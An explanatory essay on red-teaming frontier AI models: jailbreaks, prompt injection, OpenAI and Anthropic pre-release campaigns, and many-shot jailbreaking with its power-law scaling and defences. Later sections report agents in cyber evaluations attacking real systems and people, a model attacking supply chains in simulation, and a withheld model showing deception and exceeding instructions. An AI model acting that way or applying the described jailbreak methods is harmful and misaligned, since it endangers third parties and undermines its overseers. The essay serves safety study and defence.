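# Red teams and blue teams in finding new attacks on frontier AI models before release

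## What red teams and blue teams do when the target is an AI model

Red teaming an AI model means attacking it, with its developer's permission, to find flaws before someone hostile does. The attackers are called the red team. The blue team builds, monitors and repairs the model's safeguards, which are all the measures meant to stop harmful use, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and banning accounts. Either team may consist of people or AI systems. The stakes are highest with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because a more capable model is more useful to someone planning a cyberattack. Most of the targets are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks.

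### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours of red and blue teams to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) dates the practice itself only from those exercises, in the 1960s. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems.

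The roles took roughly their present form in computer security. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines the blue team as the group that defends an organisation's systems against mock attackers. A neutral "white team" helps to set the rules and referees the exercise. In this definition, the red team aims to improve the defence by showing what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders.

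That is hard to arrange. In a memorandum introducing *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the chairman of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the department's record with red teams mixed at best. According to the report, red teams typically failed because they lost their independence and began guessing what their sponsor wanted to hear, or because they had so little contact with the people they were challenging that those people dismissed them as sideline critics. The report recommends close contact without subordination, and says of red teaming that "It is not a win or lose game." Its model case was a US Navy programme, running since the early 1970s, that looked for ways an enemy might find and threaten American missile submarines. That red team had access to the details of the submarines and answered to a senior official outside the submarine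 programme's management.

Red and blue teams working on AI models rely heavily on this kind of contact. A security red team often attacks a company's network unannounced, partly to see whether the defenders notice. Before a model's release, there are no customers to protect yet, and surprise is of little use. The blue team gains more from seeing each successful attack soon after it works, while there is time to find out which safeguard failed to stop it, change that safeguard and hand the system back for another attempt. Majumdar and colleagues would also check that the repair has not caused new problems, and they regard red teaming without such a loop as done for show. The worry about capture still applies, because a red team that helps design the repairs may start attacking only what it knows they can handle.

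In 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues used one language model to attack another in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. The attacking model wrote half a million questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and a separate classifier marked 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. When the researchers rewarded the attacker for each offensive reply, more than 40% of its questions succeeded, but it relied heavily on one weakness, and 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The researchers called the work of fixing such failures before release "blue teaming". Automated attacks have since caught on, and *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) lists them alongside human testers as a usual method of red teaming.

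Later in 2022, Anthropic, a US developer, ran a much larger effort with human attackers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers against models of three sizes with four levels of protection. Larger models were harder to attack if they had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses human ratings of a model's replies. The other kinds of model showed no such trend. Anthropic also used the attacks to improve its defences. At each turn, the crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies, and Anthropic used those choices to train a scoring model, which it then used to train the safer chatbots. It released all the attacks for others to use.

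They also found that a written prompt urging the model to be helpful, honest and harmless made no discernible difference against live attackers, though it had looked effective in earlier tests with fixed questions. The result clearly illustrates one of the eight lessons that Microsoft's security testers drew from their own work in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark uses the same questions for every model, while a red team searches for questions that a particular model gets wrong.

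### The model and the layers around it

Red teams rarely attack a bare model. Wang and colleagues distinguish the model (the trained neural network) from the product (the application built on it) and the system, which also includes the monitoring, engineers, users and other surroundings. A model that is harmless on its own can become dangerous in a chatbot that can run code or make payments.

The safeguards sit at several of these levels:

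- Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests.
- Safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems, check inputs, outputs or the model's internal activity and can block a response on the spot.
- Monitoring looks back over past use for signs of misuse, sometimes with classifiers too slow or costly to run on every live exchange.
- Account controls determine who may use which version, and they work in both directions: a developer can ban an abusive user, and Anthropic also lets some users work with models whose output its classifiers do not restrict.

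Developers stack these layers because they expect each one to fail sometimes. The stack helps less when the layers fail on the same attacks. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% still get through and the second layer adds nothing. For this reason, Wang and colleagues advise testing each safeguard alone as well as part of the stack, since a strong safeguard can hide another's weakness.

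### Jailbreaks, injections and attack classes

A harmless stand-in makes the vocabulary easier. Imagine a public library whose chatbot must never reveal how a novel ends.

A *jailbreak* is an input, or a sequence of inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a reader jailbreaks the chatbot if they get it to reveal the murderer in a detective story by presenting the question as part of a game.

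A *universal jailbreak* is one technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Some are more universal than others. In 2025, Anthropic was most worried about techniques that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions within one domain, which is far less than everything the model knows. When the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, government, commercial and in-house red teams had spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards, and Anthropic reported that none had found a universal jailbreak.

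A *prompt injection* is an instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, that diverts the agent from its user's task. The victim is usually the user. For example, a reader asks the library's chatbot to summarise some book reviews, but one of the pages contains an instruction to praise a certain publisher, and the chatbot's summary promotes that publisher. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the problem to how developers build these applications. They combine their own instructions and untrusted text in one prompt, then act as though there were a firm boundary between the two, but current language models don't enforce one.

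An *attack class* is a family of attacks that exploit the same property of a model, so blocking one attack may not block the others. If the library's staff teach the chatbot to spot games, a second reader may still get the same ending by asking for a puppet play, because both attacks exploit the model's readiness to play a part. Ganguli and colleagues described such a class in 2022 and called it "roleplay attacks". They found it through informal testing among themselves, and it does not appear in their released collection of nearly 39,000 crowdworker attacks. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with many examples of bad behaviour, belongs to a different class because it exploits the model's tendency to continue a pattern.

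### Why a flaw in a model is unlike a flaw in software

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) traces most common software vulnerabilities to isolated mistakes that small changes to the code can often fix. For example, if a program accepts whatever a user types into a form without checking it, a programmer can add the missing check and run the program again.

A language model has no equivalent line of code to correct. Its behaviour comes from billions of parameters that training adjusted together, and researchers can seldom say why a given input led to a given failure. Occasionally they can trace a failure to its source, as when Perez and colleagues found that an offensive joke told by a model occurred 546 times in its training text. But removing those copies helps only models later trained on that text and doesn't change the existing one.

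The variety of possible inputs also makes a model hard to test. A tester can work through the ways of misusing a web form's few fields, but a model accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the pieces of words in which models read and write), there are about 10^470 possible messages of 100 tokens. Even if nearly all of them are gibberish, the rest are too many to test. Perez and colleagues concluded that defenders must stop every attack, since an attacker needs only one success. They also noted that an internal red team has a head start, can query the model without limit, and has access to its internals and training data.

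Models usually pick each word by a weighted random draw, so the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts, so a single blocked attempt is weak evidence that the flaw has been fixed. Ganguli and colleagues took advantage of this randomness by showing crowdworkers two replies at every turn, which gave them twice as many opportunities to catch a bad one.

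Fixing a weakness can also cause harmless requests to be blocked. Soon after Fable 5's release, researchers at Amazon reported a way past its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier in response. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Some of these wrongly blocked requests, called false positives, are deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that its classifiers block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. For biology, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months, and it later rewrote the classifier's rules to allow benign uses. There was a similar trade-off in the 2022 crowdworker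 study, where the models that were hardest to attack produced sixteen candidate replies and kept the least harmful. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that these models tended to be harmless by being evasive.

Conventional computing has lasting flaws too, so the contrast with AI models can be overstated. Sinha and colleagues give the example of Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors that nobody can fully patch. Engineers block the known exploits and make new ones harder to develop. The same researchers suggest borrowing a practice from security, where one catalogue lists types of weakness and another lists individual flaws. Attack classes would go in the first kind of catalogue and working attacks in the second. That seems right, and it guards against the natural mistake of treating a whole class as solved because one attack in it has stopped working.

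### What a model can do and whether its safeguards hold

People often confuse two kinds of test. A capability test measures how well a model performs a dangerous task with no safeguards in the way. A safeguard test checks whether an attacker can get past the safeguards and use that ability. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 illustrate the difference because they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. A finding about what the underlying model can do applies to both, but a finding that Fable 5's classifiers withstood attack is not evidence about Mythos 5.

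Mixing up the two leads to errors in both directions. If a model refuses a tester's questions, the tester may conclude from its score that it lacks an ability it merely declined to show. An attack can also get past every safeguard and produce a useless answer. Ganguli and colleagues doubted that their crowdworkers could tell whether a model's answers about weapons or drugs were any good, and they found that the model had made up some of the "personal information" the attacks extracted.

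The Amazon report was one such case. The technique got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to several less capable models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration. On that evidence, the safeguards had let something through, but an attacker would have gained little that weaker models did not already offer. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and the US government had taken the report seriously enough to put export controls on both models for more than two weeks.

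## How a testing campaign before release is run

The developer first decides which harms to test for, chooses testers and gives them access to the model. The testers attack it and report what worked. The developer then reproduces each attack, repairs the safeguards and returns the system for more testing. This cycle repeats several times before someone decides whether to release the model. The release may come before anyone outside the company has checked the last repair.

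OpenAI, the US developer of ChatGPT, has described several of its campaigns in system cards, the safety documents it publishes alongside new models. The company is describing its own work, so these accounts deserve some suspicion, though parts of them are easy to believe because they are unflattering to the company.

### Deciding which harms count

Developers can't test a model against every possible misuse, so they begin with a threat model, which describes who might use the AI model to do serious harm, how they would do it and what is stopping them now. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists the three cyber disasters the company most wants to prevent: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. OpenAI judged that the groups who might attempt these are short of skill,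 hardware and money, and it designed its safeguards to stop the model from making up the shortfall. It also wanted to stop small, moderately skilled groups from attacking large numbers of poorly defended targets.

The threat model also determines what testers should look for. OpenAI worries much more about universal jailbreaks than about ones that work on a single request, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needs its own jailbreak, OpenAI argues, the model does the task worse and the attacker's costs rise exponentially.

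The effort an attack takes grows exponentially with the number of messages it needs only if being blocked has consequences, such as losing the account. If each message has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards and the attack needs 50 successful messages, an attacker whose attempt ends at the first block has about a 0.5% chance of finishing. An attacker who can try again after each block will finish after about 56 messages on average. OpenAI makes this link for biology, where it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help and counts on "frequent refusals or bans" to get in the way.

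Testers also need concrete requests to try. OpenAI developed four scenarios for biological dangers that it expects only from future models, and it keeps them private in case they help an attacker. It showed them to selected outsiders and then wrote six stand-in tasks. When red-teamers attempted those tasks, the safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts. The choice of requests affects the result, because testers judge whether a jailbreak is universal by the requests they try it on.

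By September 2026, when it released its next flagship, OpenAI had widened the scope. The threat model in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes users who split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts, as well as harmful actions that no one asked the model to take. A red team that sends harmful requests one conversation at a time would miss both.

### Choosing the testers

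A developer's own staff know the system best. Much of OpenAI's internal red teaming of Astra relied on reading the safeguard policies and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But internal testers lack independence. The Defense Science Board warned about red teams that guess what their sponsor wants to hear, and this applies with some force to employees whose company is waiting to launch.

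Contracted specialists are more independent of the developer and often have skills it is short of. SecureBio, for example, checked whether Astra's safeguards refused dangerous biological requests and allowed harmless ones. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards and four attacked Astra's, using a mixture of human and automated methods. OpenAI prefers testers it has worked with before, so that they don't start afresh with every model. This saves time, but the testers then want repeat business from the company they are attacking, and they may keep looking in the same places.

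Government institutes don't have that commercial interest. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has been evaluating frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits both with deep expertise in national security. Their main weakness as testers is that they work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements. The developer decides what they see and when, and the agreements give them no power to hold back a release.

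CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf, shows what such a team can add. CAISI had early access to the product and then attacked the released version in July 2025. It found two unknown security flaws, but first thought they were useless to attackers because of other protections. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. A team that knew only conventional security, or only jailbreaks, would probably have missed the combined attack. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

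Automated attackers can make far more attempts than any team of people. Some developers train models specially for this work, while other automated methods search for better attacks without any training. Both need a score to optimise, and they can get stuck repeating one kind of attack, as Perez and colleagues' attacker did. They also find only what the scoring can recognise, and a person still has to decide whether an unexpected result is important.

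### Granting access

Testers can attack different versions of the same system, and each version answers a different question:

- *The model alone.* OpenAI runs some of its own jailbreak tests without the classifiers that surround the model in the finished product, to measure what this one layer can withstand. The scoring for OpenAI's Astra tests is strict. If the attacker gets ten attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all ten.
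- *The full system.* Here testers face roughly what a real attacker would face, and they can find faults in the way the layers fit together. In 2025, AISI found faults in how OpenAI had configured its products that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation at all.
- *A version with safeguards off.* OpenAI has given AISI "helpful-only" models, which lack some of the usual guardrails. Testers can use such a model to estimate what an attacker would gain from a perfect jailbreak. OpenAI also switched off selected safeguards so that AISI could probe parts of the system separately, much as Wang and colleagues advise.

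Some testers can also see information that ordinary users can't. This is called grey-box testing, while in black-box testing the attacker sees only the system's replies. During the GPT-5.6 campaign, OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of the policies and the classifiers' verdicts as they happened. The private testers could also see the monitor's reasoning and the verdicts. When a request fails, a grey-box tester can find out which safeguard blocked it and why, then adjust the next attempt.

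Such access speeds up the search but makes the results harder to interpret. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI had turned off the system that bans accounts. Towards the end, AISI could still find universal attacks on the full moderation system, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many moderation flags. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary account before its user found such an attack. That is somewhat reassuring, but a patient attacker could spread the work over many accounts, a possibility OpenAI later included in its threat model for Astra.

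### From a working attack to a tested repair

A report that an attack worked is of little use to the blue team without details. For Astra, OpenAI asked its private testers to share every step of each attack so that its staff could reproduce it. The blue team also needs to know how often an attack succeeded before a repair to tell whether the repair worked, because the same attack can succeed once and then fail.

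Testers next separate serious attacks from minor ones. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI first checked whether an attack drew forbidden answers on several different examples. It then tried the attack on CyberGym and ExploitBench, two collections of long cybersecurity tasks, because its highest priority was to block jailbreaks that keep working while the model carries out a long task with software tools. For Astra, it also graded jailbreaks by how much they damaged the model's performance. This is sensible because counting only successful bypasses would overstate the danger of a jailbreak that leaves the model too impaired to finish the task.

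Between May and August 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, which led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the two teams met about once a week. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, and others led it to correct how it enforced its policies or train its classifiers further. AISI then attacked the strengthened version, and OpenAI sometimes built a special configuration to help AISI follow up an earlier result.

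Retesting can mean rerunning attacks the team already knows, which is a regression test, or searching for new ones. OpenAI did both for Astra. Known cyber jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, and neither did systematic variations on established attacks. But the search for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added defences against them. If it had stopped after the regression tests and the variations, Astra's safeguards would have looked much better than they were.

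### The GPT-5.6 campaign

OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, on 9 July 2026. It classed all three as High, the second-highest level on its risk scale, for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical dangers. In a capability test by AISI, Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for the previous flagship, GPT-5.5. AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks if someone had already given it access and told it to attack.

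Besides training Sol to refuse harmful requests, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If the activity looks dangerous, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. In another system, a fast classifier screens every conversation for messages on sensitive topics and sends them to a slower model, which reasons about whether the response breaks the rules. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, this monitoring caught 94.8% of the biological cases but only 80.6% of the cyber ones.

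OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The unit is an hour on the equivalent of an A100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, so the total is like running one such chip for about 80 years. OpenAI tried several methods, including reinforcement learning, and then measured its best jailbreak on CyberGym:

| Condition | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
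| With the jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, against the safeguards as they first stood | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, after further repairs | 0% |

The first two rows are almost the same, which means that the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's abilities. Nearly all the protection came from the safeguards, which at first let through about an eighth of what the attacker could otherwise have achieved. The 0% after the repair is a good result, but it applies to only one attack, which OpenAI's engineers could examine while they worked.

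The four private organisations had access from 3 June, just over five weeks before launch. OpenAI reports that it mitigated all their findings before release, but it doesn't describe them or say how many there were.

AISI's results were much worse for the safeguards. It tested in several rounds, and OpenAI made improvements between them, but AISI still found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round up to the card's publication. Some let the model carry out long tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. AISI often developed a jailbreak in only hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its abilities on public tests of offensive cybersecurity. By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that AISI had reported, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

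OpenAI had worked on blocking the specific attacks it knew about, but its most successful outside testers thought the underlying weakness was still there. The automated search used eighty chip-years of computing, and its best attack solved 10% of the tasks before repairs, while AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks within hours. OpenAI doesn't report how AISI's jailbreaks scored on the same measure against live safeguards, so readers can't compare the two exactly from the card. Even so, the amount of computing spent on a search doesn't measure how thoroughly the search covered the possible attacks.

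OpenAI released the models anyway, for defensible reasons. It thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and it aims to make finding them take "considerable time and effort". It also relies on other barriers, such as reviewing and banning accounts. It set Sol's cyber safeguards to block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, accepting more false positives, and planned to loosen them as it learned from real use. In OpenAI's own capability tests, Sol and Terra could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help.

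"Within hours" doesn't sound like considerable time and effort. AISI's testers are experts and had a privileged view of the safeguards, so an ordinary criminal would surely need longer. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much longer, though that figure would settle the matter. Testing continued during a preview period before the broad release, according to OpenAI, which also promised to keep its automated attackers running afterwards.

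### GPT-5.5 and the repair that AISI could not check

A few months earlier, AISI had tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop. The safeguards were meant to restrict considerable cyber ability, since GPT-5.5 was only the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations.

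OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. AISI should have had the chance to attack the final version, but the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify whether the fixes worked. Nothing in the card indicates that OpenAI postponed the launch to find out.

The repairs may well have been good. OpenAI reports that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its campaigns with outside red-teamers. But this was a regression test, which only checked attacks already found by teams other than AISI. AISI, which had broken the safeguards in six hours, never got a proper second attempt at the final version. It did get repeated attempts at GPT-5.6, and it succeeded in every round.

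A safeguard test covers only one configuration, and companies adjust their safeguards right up to launch. Unless the testers have the version that customers will get, a strong result may describe a configuration that no customer will use. Checking the configuration takes little effort compared with using 700,000 GPU hours, so it seems odd for such an important campaign to fail on this.

### Deciding on release

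A universal jailbreak doesn't automatically stop a release at OpenAI. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, the top level, it also requires adequate safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. For GPT-5.6, the advisory group worked from an internal report with details that OpenAI left out of the public card because they might help attackers.

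This standard depends heavily on how "sufficiently" is interpreted, and the people who interpret it work for the company that wants to launch. The standard has also changed. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk", but that under the revised framework it would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Safety experts disagreed about the changes.

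Legal duties now apply alongside the company's own rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework groups the catastrophic risks covered by the Californian act with the "systemic" risks covered by the EU's AI Act, and describes one process for assessing and reducing both. The process covers released models and, in some cases, models OpenAI uses internally that might get around human oversight. The framework is OpenAI's own reading of what the law requires.

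The delays to GPT-6 Astra show that the framework had some effect before a launch. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation.

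By then, OpenAI had another reason to be cautious, since testing can itself do harm. In July 2026, AI agents taking one of its cyber evaluations compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AISI has also disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

The Hugging Face incident delayed Astra's development, although Astra was not involved in it. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, explains that the company paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to secure its training systems. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. It also delayed parts of Astra's release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. OpenAI then confirmed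 that Astra was Critical, declared that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and released the model on 3 September, initially restricting access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

Outside testing of Astra's safeguards went better than it had for GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, the four private organisations found no jailbreaks that met its criteria, which required an attack to work broadly and leave the model capable. That is encouraging, but OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that needed repairs.

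Tests of the model's own conduct had more mixed results. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best does what its developers and users intend. On 28 September, AISI published a new evaluation in which Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The two organisations used different tests, so both findings could be right. AISI's results came more than three weeks after the release, too late to affect the decision to release the model.

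On the same day, after the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Both reasons concern what the model did of its own accord rather than jailbreaks, which had not kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 while AISI was still finding ways past its safeguards.

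## Why longer context windows opened a new class of attack

A language model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens. The developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has added all have to fit inside it. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) note in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that the largest windows grew during 2023 from around 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to 10 million, enough for several novels.

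Developers extended context windows so that models could do more useful work, such as answering questions about a whole contract or looking for a bug in a large program. But a longer window also gives an attacker much more room. In research led by Anthropic, Anil and colleagues studied this danger using a simple attack called many-shot jailbreaking. The attacker fills the prompt with an invented dialogue in which an AI assistant complies with one harmful request after another, then adds the real request at the end. Other researchers had already tried this with a handful of examples, and the longer windows made room for hundreds.

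### How a model learns from its prompt

The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without changing its parameters. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will usually give the French translation. More examples tend to help, which is one reason long context windows are valuable. A company can put 300 old customer complaints in the prompt, each labeled with the right category, and the model can then sort new ones without retraining.

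The same ability works against safety training. A model trained to predict text will most likely continue a list of fifty word pairs with another pair, and two hundred exchanges in which an assistant answers dangerous questions with another answer. Safety training makes refusals more probable, which is usually enough when the prompt contains only five such exchanges. Each further example makes an answer more likely, and with enough of them the model becomes more likely to answer than to refuse.

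Anil and colleagues cite a theoretical result that supports this. If a model treats its prompt as evidence about what kind of text it is reading, and updates on that evidence by Bayes' rule, then for any behaviour it is capable of, some sufficiently long prompt will bring it out. Real models may not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the result suggests that the problem could be hard to train away. Developers also want to keep in-context learning, so they can't simply teach a model to ignore the examples in its prompt.

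### How well the attack worked

The experiments used Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all models from 2023 that have since been superseded. Anil and colleagues tried to get them to help with harmful acts such as spreading disinformation, give malign answers to yes-or-no questions about their personality, and insult users who had asked something harmless.

The attack had no effect on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256. On the harmful requests, the success rate was still rising when the researchers extended the prompt to nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models.

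An attacker who wants forbidden information usually can't write hundreds of examples that already contain it, so the researchers tested whether examples on other subjects would work. Examples of discrimination alone did not get Claude 2.0 to help with deception, but a mixture from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. This makes the attack much more worrying, and the researchers suggested that a long and varied enough prompt might be a universal jailbreak.

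Some team members also repeated the work independently, with their own code, on HarmBench, a public benchmark for comparing jailbreaks. Against Claude 2.0, many-shot jailbreaking succeeded more often than the other techniques in the benchmark, sometimes by a wide margin. The basic attack required access through a programming interface, because the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude websites did not let users insert an invented conversation history.

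### The scaling law

The attack also became more effective in a regular way. For prompts of different lengths, Anil and colleagues measured the probability that the model assigned to particular harmful responses. They took the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0 for a response the model is certain to give and rises as the response becomes less likely. The average followed a power law:

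−log P(harmful response) ≈ C × n^(−α) + K

n is the number of examples in the prompt. C sets the height of the curve, and so how unlikely the harmful response is when there are very few examples. The exponent α sets how quickly the model's resistance falls as the attacker adds more. K is the curve's floor, and if it is above zero, the harmful response never becomes certain, however long the prompt. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line with slope −α on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes.

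With this measure, a red team can detect changes that a count of successes would miss. An attack might fail 100 times out of 100 both before and after a repair, even if the repair made the harmful response a thousand times less likely. A tester can also extend the line to estimate how long a prompt would have to be for the attack to start working.

The researchers found that models' performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, also improved with the number of examples, following a similar power law. They took this as some evidence that the attack and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. The evidence is fairly weak, because they also showed that two different mechanisms in a simplified model would each produce a power law.

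Larger models were often more vulnerable. Within the Claude 2.0 family, the larger versions had a higher α, which means they learned faster from the examples and complied after fewer of them. Larger models also tend to know more that could help an attacker.

### Why more safety training only delayed the attack

Anil and colleagues then tested whether training could solve the problem. They measured the curve during the two usual stages of safety training, in which a model first imitates good replies and then receives rewards for producing them. Both stages raised C and left α about the same. They also trained models to give harmless replies to many-shot attacks of up to ten examples, which again raised C but hardly changed α and K.

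Suppose, for example, that the harmful response is a one-word answer to a yes-or-no question, K is 0, α is 0.5 and C is 8. More safety training then quadruples C to 32.

| Examples in the prompt | Chance of the harmful answer, C = 8 | Chance after more training, C = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | practically 0% |
| 16 | 14% | 0.03% |
| 64 | 37% | 2% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 37% |

The attacker now needs 16 times as many examples for the same result, because the square root of 16 is 4, which cancels the fourfold rise in C. If each example takes 300 tokens, a window of 32,000 tokens holds about 106 of them. At that length, the training cuts the attacker's best chance from 46% to under 5%, so the repair appears to work. But if the developer later extends the window to a million tokens, without weakening the safety training, more than 3,000 examples fit and the chance rises to 57%, which is higher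 than the 46% before the repair.

Lowering α would help far more. In the same example, with C at 8, the attacker needs 64 examples for a 37% chance of success. If training cut α from 0.5 to 0.1, the attacker would need about a billion examples for the same chance.

Anil and colleagues accept that raising C might be enough for a product whose window stays the same size, but an attacker may be able to push C back down. When the researchers combined many-shot jailbreaking with another published technique that sets a model's goals against each other, harmful responses became more likely at every length they tested. In the invented example, a second technique that halved C would cut the number of examples needed to a quarter. Adding a computer-optimised string of characters had mixed effects, depending on the number of examples.

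Panickssery, who had worked on the original study, and Ackerman later got a better result from training in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025). They fine-tuned, or further trained, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on about 4,000 examples. These mixed ordinary conversations with many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer. They combined this with input sanitisation, which removes the special markers that identify who is speaking from a user's text. The training set included attacks altered to get past that filter, and the researchers think this variety is why their training worked better.

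Before training, 48 examples got the model to insult the user in about 96% of cases. Afterwards, judges found at least 97% of its replies appropriate. The training made the harmful response less likely to begin with, and on three of the four test sets, adding examples no longer made it more likely. The model still learned a harmless new task from examples as well as before, and it refused fewer harmless requests.

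This shows that the slope can be changed, but the tests covered only short prompts, within what the researchers give as an 8,192-token window. On the fourth test set, the harmful response still became more likely with more examples. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the repaired model would begin to fail there at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which they describe as four times its window. However, in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The projected failure point is therefore well within the prompt lengths people can use with this model.

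### Changing the prompt instead of the model

Anil and colleagues had more success with defences that alter the prompt before the model reads it. They tested two of them on requests about deception. Without a defence, an attack with 205 examples succeeded 61% of the time. Putting examples of refusals at the start of the prompt reduced the success rate only to 54%, but putting a written warning about jailbreaks before and after the user's text reduced it to 2%.

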